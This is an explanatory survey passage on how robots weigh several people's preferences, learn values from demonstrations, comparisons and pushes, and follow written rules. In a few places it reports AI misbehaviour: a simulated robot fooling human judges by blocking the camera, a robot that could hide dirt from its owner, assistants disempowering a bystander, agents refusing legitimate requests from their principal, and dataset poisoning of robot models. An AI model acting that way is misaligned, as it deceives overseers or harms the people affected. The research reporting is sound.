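Suppose the robot asks everyone for their payoffs and maximises the sum. Recording nowhere is worth 3 to the housemate, and recording at the door is worth 1. If he reports −1 for the door, its sum falls to 4 and the robot records nowhere. The owner can also misreport by claiming that recording everywhere is worth 17 to her, which raises its sum to 7. Maximising the payoff of the worst-off person is no safer, because if the owner reports −2 for recording nowhere, the robot chooses the door.

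The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that the problem extends beyond these rules. If a procedure has three or more possible outcomes, does not use chance, and allows people to have any preferences, it can prevent people from ever gaining by misreporting only if one person decides alone. In 1978 he extended the result to procedures that use chance. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues explain in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) that the only manipulation-proof procedures are lotteries over procedures that each either have just two possible outcomes or let one person choose.

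The household could therefore remove "the door" from the options and vote, in which case "nowhere" would win two to one. It could let the owner decide, and she would choose "everywhere". Or it could draw lots for who decides, which gives an average sum of $(-2 + 5 + 5)/3 \approx 2.7$, less than half the sum for "the door". People have no reason to lie under any of these procedures, but no procedure ever selects "the door".

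Economists have two standard ways around the theorem. The first works when the options can be put in order and each person's payoff falls with distance from their favourite. That is true here, where the three options run from most recording to least. The robot can ask each person only for their favourite and choose the median, which here is to record nowhere, and no one gains by lying. The second is to charge people for the effect of their reports on others. The housemate's lie lowers the other two's combined payoff by 3 points and raises his by 2, so he would not lie if he had to pay for their loss. But a housemate who truly minded the door camera that much would also have to pay 3, just to keep a robot from filming him in his own home.

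The same problem arises when a robot learns from comparisons, where people see two behaviours and pick the better one. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues show that one strategic person can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by overstating their concern for something that affects nobody. In the worst case, any method that fully removes the incentive to misreport achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total benefit for $k$ people.

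One partial remedy for exaggerated preferences is to estimate how much each person cares about each feature and take the median. Suppose three people's true weights for quietness are 1, 2 and 3. If the third person claims 30 instead, the average rises from 2 to 11 but the median stays at 2. The protection against exaggeration is approximate, and it assumes that the robot can adjust each feature independently. Machines often can't do this, since a quieter vacuum cleaner may also be slower.

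### Demonstrations that cost something

A multi-principal assistance game extends the single-person assistance game to one robot and several people with different goals. The robot tries to maximise some combination of their payoffs, usually the sum, while each person cares about their own, so the game is no longer fully cooperative. Fickinger and colleagues study a version in which the people first demonstrate what they want and the robot then acts.

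Some common methods make the robot match the average of the demonstrations. Suppose one person wants it to pass at a distance of 1 metre and another wants 2 metres. The second can demonstrate 3 metres, which makes the average the 2 metres she wants. Fickinger and colleagues give an algorithm that quickly finds the best exaggeration in more complicated tasks, so the difficulty of working it out does not prevent this kind of manipulation.

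Their remedy is to learn from work that people do for themselves. If a robot decides which chores to prioritise by watching the household, someone who wants it to favour the bathroom could scrub the bathroom every evening, but would have to give up those evenings. Formally, person $i$ picks the demonstration $\tau_i$ that maximises

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[R_i(\tau_R)\right]$$

where $\tau_R$ is what the robot does afterwards and $\beta$ is how much the person's own results matter relative to the robot's. Take a single choice with whole-number payoffs from 0 to $M$. Picking anything but the best option costs the person at least $\beta$, because the next best is at least 1 point lower. Steering the robot can gain them at most $M$. So if $\beta > M$, honest work is the best policy whatever the robot does with it. For payoffs that are not whole numbers, the condition is $\beta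 > M/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between anyone's best and next-best option.

In the recording example, if each person's payoffs start from zero at their worst option, $M$ is 9 and $\gamma$ is 2. Each person would have to live with a setting they chose themselves for more than four and a half days for every day under the robot's choice. This is a serious limitation, because people buy robots to repeat a task many times after a few demonstrations, which makes $\beta$ small. In a simulation on a small grid, the strategic person became honest only once $\beta$ exceeded about 100.

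Smaller personal consequences still discourage strategic voting. When three voters choose among three options and the most popular option wins, a third of possible preferences give a voter some reason to vote strategically if only the group's choice affects them. The share falls to a ninth when a voter's own choice matters as much as the group's. Fickinger and colleagues also discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that pranksters taught to make racist remarks within a day of its release in 2016. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where posting abuse has consequences.

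The robot can miss the best compromise even when everyone demonstrates their preferences honestly. In the flat, one person would demonstrate recording everywhere and two would demonstrate recording nowhere. The door is nobody's favourite, so the robot would never learn that it has the largest sum. An earlier paper by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, proves that a robot loses nothing if it watches one perfectly rational person and then commits to a choice, but that with several people its losses can grow for as long as it operates.

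Both papers propose that people take turns to choose an action, which the robot carries out only if that person has not chosen it before. This reveals their second and third choices. A second choice earns an option half a point, and a third choice earns it a third of a point. The robot then draws its action by a lottery that favours high scores. With $m$ options, the best possible sum exceeds the expected sum by a factor that grows no faster than $\sqrt{m \log m}$. That bound covers the worst case and offers little reassurance in the flat, where the door scores 1.5 points, everywhere scores 1.67 and nowhere scores 2.33.

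### Penalties for harming bystanders

A visitor may never give the robot a demonstration to learn from. Another approach keeps the robot's assigned task and adds a penalty for side effects. According to *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), earlier work had dealt with one agent's effects on its environment, and accounting for other agents requires knowing how the agent's actions affect their rewards.

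In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) multiply other people's expected future payoffs by a "caring coefficient" and add the result to the robot's reward. In one simulation, two agents each need the only key to a workshop. With a coefficient of zero, the first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second scores −123. With any coefficient between about 0.011 and 1, the first agent returns the key, which lowers its own score by 1 point and raises the second agent's by 90. A very small weight on other people can therefore prevent a lot of harm when being considerate reduces the robot's own payoff only slightly.

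A large weight can also cause problems. In another example, one agent loses 20 points whenever someone walks through its garden. If the robot gives the gardener a weight of 1, it walks around the garden, but with a weight of 10 it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to go around too.

One variant penalises the robot for making others worse off than they were at the start but does not reward it for helping them, so its behaviour depends heavily on the starting point. If the robot in the flat begins with its camera off, any recording makes both other people worse off and the penalty applies. If it is already recording everywhere when the penalty takes effect, it keeps filming, because continuing makes nobody worse off and switching the camera off earns nothing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also point out that a robot penalised at the end of its task may gain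 by never finishing.

These penalties require an estimate of other people's payoffs. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) obtains one by projecting some of the robot's own rewards onto other people. This might work for collisions, which are bad for both the robot and the person. It would fail for filming people, because the robot's reward has no term for its own privacy.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measure empowerment, which is how strongly a person's actions determine what happens next. This measure doesn't require knowing anyone's goals. An assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander's empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 400 layouts of a small grid in which the assistant moves boxes to help a user while a bystander pursues his own goals. The assistant disempowered the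 bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on its abilities and objective.

Both extremes occurred in the version where the assistant could also freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant that inferred and helped with the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, often by freezing him when he moved near the user. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered him in 27%. The researchers suggest that the first assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the second already expected him to move at random.

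The choice of baseline also affects these figures. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant leaves him there. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move the box, but he is no worse off than if the assistant were switched off. The measure can also fail to reflect the housemate's complaint at all, since he can walk wherever he likes while the robot films him.

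### Comparing one person's payoff with another's

Every sum in the recording table assumes that a point means the same for the owner as for the housemate. Behaviour cannot establish this, because the housemate would make exactly the same choices if all his payoffs were twice as large. The sum rule, however, would then select "nowhere" instead of "the door". Its choice changes once each of his points counts for more than 1.5 of the owner's. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that coefficients to correct for such differences may be hard to find.

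There are several ways to put everyone's payoffs on a common scale, and choosing one is partly a choice of whom to favour. Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's payoffs add up to the same total. If the three people's payoffs start from 0 and each person's add up to 1, nowhere beats the door by 1.23 to 1.20. If each person's payoffs instead run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, the door wins by 2.03 to 2.00. The second scale also reverses the result of the rule that protects the worst-off, which now favours the door because having no recording leaves the owner at 0.

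*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) has the robot weigh reasons instead of adding payoffs. Its example is a robot that tests the mobility of frail patients, where a caregiver may want to repeat a test and the patient may not. Each argument has a starting strength between 0 and 1 and supports or attacks others. Suppose both options start at 0.5, the caregiver's argument has strength 0.7 and the patient's has 0.6. The paper's formula then gives 0.505 for repeating the test and 0.495 for stopping. If the robot then detects a risk of falling, and this argument has strength 0.8, the score for repeating drops to 0.34 and the score for stopping rises to 0.66.

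This makes the decision easy to explain and lets the robot respond to what it observes. But the problem of comparison remains, because someone must still choose the starting strength of each reason, such as 0.7 for the caregiver's and 0.6 for the patient's. Civit and colleagues illustrate the method with a case study and show that these starting strengths can change the outcome. They write that there has been little research on robots that decide between several users' competing preferences.

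### Owner first, equal weight, or limits that no sum can lift

One argument for giving the owner priority is that someone has to settle disputes. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents that work for different principals, points out that a single principal can resolve any conflict by decree, but that this fallback doesn't exist when there are several independent principals. Two further arguments are that the owner paid for the robot and may have to answer for what it does.

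Another argument is that a robot that helps whoever is speaking can easily be turned against the person it is meant to represent. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 language models as representatives in situations such as selling a car, where the buyer presses for the seller's secret minimum price. Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing legitimate requests from the person they represented. These were text conversations, and Li works for a company that sells such representatives. The comparison to a robot in a shared home is also limited, because a car buyer can walk away, while a housemate lives there.

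Giving the owner priority is therefore defensible only within limits, and those limits provide most of the housemate's protection. If the household rules out recording everywhere, the owner's next choice is recording at the door, which is also the option with the largest sum.

Those who favour equal weight can reply that buying a machine does not make the owner's comfort more important than her housemate's. Equal weight also takes account of losses that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues tried it in 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander. When they gave his empowerment the same weight as hers, his increased in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user's own score fell significantly. They note that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize". An owner might not keep a robot that serves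 every guest as much as it serves her.

Equal weight can also leave minorities badly off. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe that a single robot policy for all users often neglects minority preferences. They instead group users with similar preferences and train one policy for each group. They tested this approach on simulated walking robots. It suits people who each have their own robot, but it cannot help two people who disagree about a camera in the kitchen they share.

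The case for rights is clearest when the owner has a lot to gain. If she found a buyer for her footage and recording everywhere really became worth 17 to her, the sum rule would favor it, even though the housemate would lose as much as before. A right removes the option from $F$ before anyone adds up payoffs. It also makes exaggeration less useful, since no claim about the footage's value can bring the option back.

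Engineers can build such an ordering into a planner. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) derives each agent's preferences from legal requirements and ranks them strictly above the agent's individual objectives, so saving time can never compensate for breaking a legal requirement. The agents coordinate without revealing their preferences to one another.

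Strict ranking can also prevent a robot from doing its job. A robot that navigates by camera always has some chance of filming the housemate, and if avoiding this outranked everything else, it could never leave its charger. The designer has to define the limit more narrowly, for example by forbidding the robot to store images of the housemate, or accept some small probability of a breach. Rights can also conflict with each other, and someone has to write the list of rights. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes resolving such conflicts as partly a normative choice about whose interests take precedence.

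For a home, the most workable arrangement seems to be a short list of firm limits within which the owner decides what the robot does. This requires less information than adding up the preferences of everyone present, and it does not reward people for exaggerating their preferences. It is harder to defend in a hospital or shared workplace, where the owner may be the person the robot affects least.

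### People the robot never meets

All of these models start from a list of people, and most need those people to report payoffs or demonstrate preferences. A passer-by whom the door camera films has no chance to do either. Suppose each passer-by loses 1 point from the door camera and nothing if the robot does not record. Two passers-by would lower the door's total to 4, below the 5 for not recording, but the robot would keep recording because they are not in its table. Even the joint empowerment measure requires the robot to know what actions each bystander could take.

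The models also tend to assume that the people around the robot don't change their behavior in response to it. In the box-moving simulations, the bystander never learns to avoid the assistant, whereas a real housemate might stop using the kitchen. The models also omit one person's power over another. If the housemate rents his room from the owner, he may say he doesn't mind the camera even if he does. A procedure that ensures he can't get a better result from the robot by lying does not protect him from his landlady.

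An advantage of firm limits is that they can protect people whose payoffs nobody knows. A rule that the door camera must not cover the pavement protects every passer-by, provided that whoever writes the rules considers passers-by.

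## Robot experiments that teach values by demonstration, correction and comparison

The models that involve several people take everyone's payoffs as given or rely on people to reveal them honestly. A robot in a real kitchen has to learn what matters to the people there. Since about 2000, roboticists have developed three ways for robots to learn this: people demonstrate a task, choose between two movements, or push the robot when it goes wrong. The best-known experiments are older than vision-language-action models (VLAs), but they are still useful because they involved so few features that one can check what the robot learned.

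### Demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a person's movement, whereas an ordinary planner computes a movement from a given reward function.

Suppose an arm has to carry a cup across a desk with a laptop on it. The person takes hold of the arm and guides it along a path $\xi$. The program measures the path's features $\Phi(\xi)$, here its length and the time the cup spends above the laptop. It then looks for cost weights $\theta$ that make this path likely (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed). The usual assumption is that the person is noisily rational:

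$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{-\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{-\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi')}}$$

The sum runs over all the paths she could have shown. Finally, the robot plans the path with the lowest cost under the weights it found.

Suppose there are only two paths. The direct one has length 1.0 and spends 0.6 above the laptop, while the detour has length 1.3 and spends 0.1 above it. The robot considers two possible sets of weights for these two quantities, (1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.7). The direct path has a total penalty of 1.12 under both sets. The detour's is 1.32 under the first and 0.98 under the second, so the person would demonstrate the detour 45% of the time if the first set were true and 53% if the second were. An initially undecided robot is 54% confident in the second set after seeing one detour and 85% confident after ten. If there is no laptop on the desk during the demonstrations,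 the robot learns nothing about laptops, however many demonstrations it sees.

In a 2016 experiment, Chelsea Finn and colleagues used demonstrations to teach a PR2 robot to place a plate in a dish rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another. The robot inferred a neural-network cost function for each task and succeeded far more often than with an earlier method. The experiment tested whether a robot can infer the goal of a task from examples, but it didn't include goals that the people around the robot might disagree about.

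Vision-language-action models (VLAs) mostly copy the demonstrated movements directly rather than learning a reward. A learned reward has an advantage when the scene changes. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) points out that a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will also stay close to a second one.

### Choices between two movements

Most people can watch two attempts at a task and pick the better one, even when the task is hard to demonstrate. Guiding an arm with seven joints smoothly through a whole task takes practice, and nobody can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip.

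The standard way to learn from such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the rewards of two movements, the probability that a person picks $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two movements' rewards. If the rewards are equal, the person picks each movement half the time, and if movement $A$ is better by 2 points, she picks it 88% of the time. The robot shows her pairs of movements, records her choices and adjusts the reward function $R$ to make those choices as probable as possible. It then trains on $R$, produces new movements and shows her pairs of those.

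In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The training took about 900 choices between short video clips and less than an hour of a person's time, and nobody had to write a reward for a backflip. Another of their simulated robots was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object because this looked like grasping to the people judging the clips. A home robot trained on its owner's choices has the same weakness, and could learn to sweep dirt under the rug, where she wouldn't see it.

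Each choice also carries little information, at most one bit, so it makes sense to combine choices with demonstrations and corrections. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes how to do this while a person is physically handling the robot. Earlier combined methods needed either prior information about the tasks the person might have in mind or a round of reinforcement learning to find the best movement, and neither is practical while someone is holding the arm.

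### Pushing the robot

A robot arm that works near people usually yields to a push like a spring and goes back to its plan once the person lets go. Engineers call this impedance control. It is safe, but the person has to keep pushing until the task is over.

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated the push as evidence that the robot's objective was wrong. Their program first spreads the push smoothly along the planned path $\xi_R$, keeping the start and end fixed, to estimate the path $\xi_H$ that the person intended. It compares the features of the two paths and shifts the weights. For costs, the rule is

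$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\left[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The robot then plans again with the new weights and finishes the current task accordingly.

In the earlier example of the cup and the laptop, suppose the weights are 1 for length and 0.2 for time above the laptop. The planned path has features (1.0, 0.6), and the person's push changes them to (1.3, 0.1), a difference of (0.3, −0.5). With $\alpha = 1$, subtracting this difference from the weights gives new weights of (0.7, 0.7).

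| Weights (length, laptop) | Cost of planned path | Cost of corrected path |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push: (1, 0.2) | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| Both weights updated: (0.7, 0.7) | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| Only the laptop weight updated: (1, 0.7) | 1.42 | 1.37 |

The robot now prefers the corrected path. If the step were below about 0.59, the robot would still prefer its original plan, and the person would have to push again.

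The weight on length has also fallen, from 1 to 0.7, although she may only have cared about the laptop. This can affect the robot's behaviour elsewhere. Suppose it also has a weight of 0.8 on passing close to people, and can avoid one unit of closeness by travelling one extra unit of length. Before the push, it would have gone straight past, because the detour's penalty of 1 was larger than the 0.8 penalty for closeness. The detour's penalty is now only 0.7, so the robot walks around people without having been asked to.

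The 2017 experiment avoided this problem because each task had only one weight to learn. Ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, worked beside a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. Depending on the task, the arm started out tilting the cup, lifting it too high above the table or moving it over a laptop, and the participants had to push the arm to correct it. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used only impedance control. With the learning robot, they pushed significantly less hard and for less time, and the cup's path was closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale for understanding what they wanted, they rated the learning robot 5.1 and the other 1.7. They did not find the learning robot any more predictable, and one participant remarked that after a hard push it would sometimes "fall into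 another mode".

Bajcsy and colleagues could not observe each participant's own preferences, so they set the objective themselves and showed everyone the desired path beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that a person can convey a clear goal by pushing the robot, but not that the robot would find out what she wants when she is less sure.

### Separating what the person meant from what she did

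To avoid accidental learning, Losey and colleagues propose updating only the feature that the push changed most. In the example this is the laptop time, which changed by 0.5, so the weights become (1, 0.7). The robot still prefers the corrected path, but only narrowly. The rule requires features on comparable scales, and it can choose the wrong feature. If the push had swung the arm wider and added 0.6 to the length, the robot would have lowered the weight on length to 0.4 and learned nothing about the laptop.

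In a simulation with a clumsy person who tended to pull the cup towards herself, the robot that updated every weight needed corrections at 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 for the robot that updated one weight at a time. The two robots behaved the same with a person who pushed perfectly.

The results with real people were less clear. Twelve members of the Berkeley community taught an arm that carried its cup too high and, in a second task, also held it at the wrong angle. When only the height was wrong, updating one feature at a time kept the angle weight closer to its correct value but learned the height less accurately. When both were wrong, this method produced more accurate weights. In both tasks it made fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what the robot had learned, but they did not push for less time or with less force.

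The robot could also ask which feature a person is trying to correct. Bajcsy and colleagues expected that robots with many features would have to gather this information actively. In the example, asking "Is it the laptop?" would identify the feature immediately, though an owner may not want to answer a question after every push.

### Goals and corrections outside the robot's list

All these methods learn weights for features that someone has already listed. Milli and colleagues' check for missing features, described earlier, uses a person's orders. Two other methods apply the same kind of caution to written reward functions and to physical pushes on the robot.

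Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2017, treats a written reward as evidence about the goal instead of as the goal itself. The designer wrote the reward with certain situations in mind, and it presumably produced good behaviour there. In simplified symbols, if $\tilde\theta$ is the written reward and $\theta$ the true one,

$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta) \propto P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta, \text{test situations}) \, P(\theta)$$

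The first factor is high if the behaviour that $\tilde\theta$ produces in the test situations is good by the standard of $\theta$. Suppose the kitchen robot's maker tested its score only on tables with dirty dishes. The maker would have written the same score whether putting away a jigsaw was worth +1, 0 or −50, so the score gives no evidence about which value is right. A cautious robot can plan for the worst of these values and leave the jigsaw alone.

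Hadfield-Menell and others tested the idea on simulated grids containing lava that the designer had not anticipated, and the robot learned to avoid it. But a robot this cautious also avoids harmless things it has not seen before. It might refuse to clear a fondue set because no test kitchen had one. It also needs features that at least let it distinguish jigsaws from dishes.

For corrections, Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a robot should estimate how well any of its possible objectives explains a push. Suppose the housemate pushes the robot's camera towards the floor. The robot's objectives cover only path length and laptops, and his push lengthens the path by 0.1. The ordinary rule lowers the weight on length by 0.1, which has nothing to do with what he wanted. But someone who only wanted a longer path could have got it with much less effort, so the robot has low confidence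 that its objectives explain the push. It multiplies the update by that confidence, so at a confidence of 0.1 the weight falls by only 0.01.

This prevents the robot from learning something false, but the camera may still swing back up. To respond properly, the robot needs a new feature. In later work, Bobu and others had people teach a feature by guiding the arm from places where it is strong to places where it is weak. This method suits a feature like distance from a laptop better than privacy, which depends on who is in the picture and whether they have agreed to be there.

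### Tuning VLAs on human interventions

The behaviour of a vision-language-action model (VLA) depends on billions of numbers rather than a short list of weights that can be corrected, so researchers have borrowed methods from language models. After a language model's initial training, companies train it further on human preferences. According to Sinha and colleagues, this second stage of training is far less developed for robots, partly because trying out movements in the real world is expensive and dangerous.

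Comparisons are also harder to collect. A language model can produce two answers to the same question, but a robot that has dropped a cup can't return to the moment before and try something else. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses labels of "desirable" and "undesirable" instead of comparisons. A person watches the robot and takes over with a hand controller when it gets into trouble. The program labels the ten steps before each takeover undesirable, and labels the robot's other steps and the person's movements desirable.

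Training then adjusts a score for each movement $a$ in a situation $o$:

$$r(o, a) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model chooses the movement. The score is positive if the tuned model is more likely to choose the movement than the old one was. Training raises the score of desirable movements and lowers that of undesirable ones. Another term keeps the model from moving too far from its old behaviour. The method also gives more weight to good movements that the model predicts poorly and to bad movements close to those it would choose.

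The researchers applied this to OpenVLA, an openly available VLA. They used 50 recorded runs for each of four simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and making coffee. On a real arm, they used 20 runs of fitting a square piece onto a stick.

| Training after the initial demonstrations | Success, simulated tasks | Success, real arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 65% |
| Imitating the demonstrations and the recorded runs | 39% | 65% |
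| Preference pairs with artificial bad movements | 37% | not reported |
| Preferences between stretches of movement | 41.5% | 75% |
| Good and bad labels without the extra weighting | 43.5% | not reported |
| Xia and colleagues' method | 48% | 85% |

The artificial mistakes were random disturbances of the model's own movements. Training on them made the robot perform worse, so real mistakes seem worth collecting.

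On the real arm, the tuned robot succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and the original in 13. Two equally good robots would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. Xia and colleagues also ran trials in which they moved the stick, changed its colour or replaced the tablecloth. Over all four settings, the tuned robot succeeded in 45 of 80 trials and the original in 25, which is stronger evidence of a difference.

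The robot got better at fitting a piece onto a stick. An operator could also take over because the robot was about to film someone, and the program would label the preceding steps undesirable in the same way, though nobody tested this. Because the window is fixed at ten steps, the program would also label any harmless movement just before the takeover as undesirable.

### Tuning VLAs on safety costs

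Other researchers give the VLA a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, train it to earn as much task reward as possible while keeping the expected cost below a limit $d$. A common way to do this is to put a price $\lambda$ on the cost and maximise

$$J_R - \lambda (J_C - d)$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward and $J_C$ the expected cost. Training raises the price while the cost is above the limit and lowers it again when the cost is below. If scraping past a vase saves time worth 3 points and adds one unit of cost, the robot does it at a price of 2 but not at a price of 4. On mobile manipulation tasks, *SafeVLA* reduced the cost of safety violations by 83.58% compared with the best earlier method, and task success rose by 3.85%.

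A limit on expected cost allows some bad outcomes as long as they are rare. If the limit is one collision per ten runs, a robot that collides ten times in one run and never in the next 99 still meets the limit. *VLSA* (2025) makes a related criticism, that a robot trained with such a limit has nothing to enforce a boundary while it runs, as a safety filter would.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to avoid the constant trade-off between reward and safety cost. It learns to estimate from camera images whether the robot is still in a region from which it can stay safe. Training maximises reward within that region and, near the edge, concentrates on steering the robot back. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, this cut the cumulative safety cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 over SafeVLA. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves the dangerous part of training into a world model,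 a program that predicts video of the result of each movement, so collisions cause no real damage. But Sinha and colleagues warn that such models are poor at predicting situations missing from their training data, including many of the rare accidents that matter most.

The costs in these studies come from engineers or from other models. *ShieldVLA* has a vision-language model grade the robot's behaviour against a written rubric, which saves people from labelling every step. Its 57% reduction in cost is therefore measured by that rubric. A robot could throw away someone's bank statements and still score perfectly if the rubric covered collisions and spills but not lost documents.

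### What ten people or twenty trials can establish

Small studies can detect large effects. In 2017, ten participants who pushed the arm were enough to show that learning from pushes saves effort, because each tried both versions and differences between people therefore mattered little. These studies also show, as a proof can't, that a method runs on a physical arm in real time.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about rare harms. Ten people doing three tasks twice makes 60 attempts with each robot. If 60 independent attempts produced no accidents, the accident rate could still be nearly one in 20, and repeated attempts by the same ten people provide somewhat less evidence than independent ones. Students and staff with technical backgrounds may also push a robot quite differently from a frail parent. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that their robots had only two or three features,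 all easy to understand, and that real objectives would have more. The sessions were also too short to show whether an owner's corrections stay consistent over months, or whether she eventually stops correcting the robot.

### Robots that set their own subgoals

Some robots learn without being assigned a task. They explore, set their own goals and practise reaching them, so that they have useful skills when a person asks for something. Their training rewards them for novelty, for events they failed to predict, or for getting better at something. The autonomy-alignment problem is the difficulty of keeping what such a robot learns, and how it behaves while learning, in line with what people want.

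*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways open-ended learning can go wrong. The robot may spend its time on whatever produces surprising effects and learn little of use to its owner. It may also explore things it should leave alone, for example by searching someone's bag, breaking fragile objects or entering a forbidden room.

The proposed solution distinguishes between purposes, desires and goals. A purpose is what the designer or user wants, such as having fruit sorted into containers. A "desire" is the robot's internal representation of that purpose, and the term here means only a stored target. It has to be general enough to apply in any kitchen. A goal is a specific state that satisfies the desire in one place, such as bananas in the basket and pineapples in the case. The designer can build in a desire, such as keeping the battery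 charged, or the robot can learn one from the user. The robot then concentrates its exploration on goals that serve its desires.

Purpose and desire are aligned if they correspond to the same goal states in every setting. Suppose the owner's purpose is a table free of dirty dishes, and the robot has learned "nothing on the table". The two agree as long as the table holds only dirty dishes, but if someone starts a jigsaw there, the robot will want to clear that away too. Baldassarre and colleagues list this alignment as an open problem, along with how a robot should choose between several desires. They leave the wider question of human values outside the scope of their paper. Their framework clarifies where errors can enter, but the robot still has to learn the purpose from someone, through methods like those above.

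### Whose values the robot learns

The people who teach a robot are seldom the people it might harm. In these experiments, the teachers were volunteers pursuing an objective set by the researchers, or operators trying to finish a task. Sometimes there is no human judge. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) lists robotics methods that learn preferences from a teacher model, or learn a reward by ranking video frames by when they occur. Outsiders can also influence what a robot learns. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a customer can plant malicious behaviour in a model by submitting a poisoned dataset to a fine-tuning service.

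Physical correction looks more promising for bystanders because anyone within reach can push, but the rule for learning from pushes assumes that they all come from one person with one set of weights. Suppose the laptop belongs to the housemate. He pushes the arm away from it, which raises the laptop's weight from 0.2 to 0.7. The owner is in a hurry and pushes the arm back twice. If each of her pushes lowers the weight by as much as his raised it, the weight falls to −0.3, and the robot treats time above the laptop as a benefit unless the designer has set a minimum weight of zero. Because the changes add up, whoever is at home more often, or pushes more often, has more influence.

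The robot could instead keep separate weights for each person. It would then need a rule for combining them, and comparing one person's payoffs with another's is difficult. It would also need to identify who was pushing it, most obviously by filming the housemate.

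## Robot experiments with written rules and enforced limits

What a robot learns from demonstrations and pushes depends on who teaches it. Designers can also write rules for it in advance, or add limits that apply whatever it has learned. The most famous rules come from Isaac Asimov's 1942 short story *Runaround*. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the other two.

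### Conflicts within a single rule

Asimov's ranking settles some of the conflicts in the flat. If filming harms the housemate, the First Law outranks the owner's order to film him, and the robot refuses. But suppose the owner starts having fainting fits, and the robot needs its camera to detect a fall. Switching the camera off could let her come to harm, but leaving it on harms the housemate if losing his privacy counts as harm. Both harms fall under the First Law. The ranking compares actions by one score per law, but here the First Law gives each action two scores, one for each person, and the ranking does not combine them.

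The Second Law has the same gap, since it covers orders from any human being and does not mention owners. If she tells the robot to film and he tells it to stop, the robot has two orders of equal rank.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested a conflict of this kind with small wheeled robots. Every half second, a program simulated about 30 possible movements, up to ten seconds ahead, and estimated the danger to the robot and to anyone nearby. They illustrate the method with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole, rating danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

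| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight on | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right, into the person's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If every action leaves the person equally safe, the robot does whatever is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it turns right and risks a slow collision with her, because that is less dangerous for her than falling in.

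In the experiments, a second robot stood in for the person and drove straight towards a virtual hole that it could not sense. The first robot left its route and intercepted it in every run. The researchers then added another stand-in, which approached the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, the first robot saved one stand-in 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

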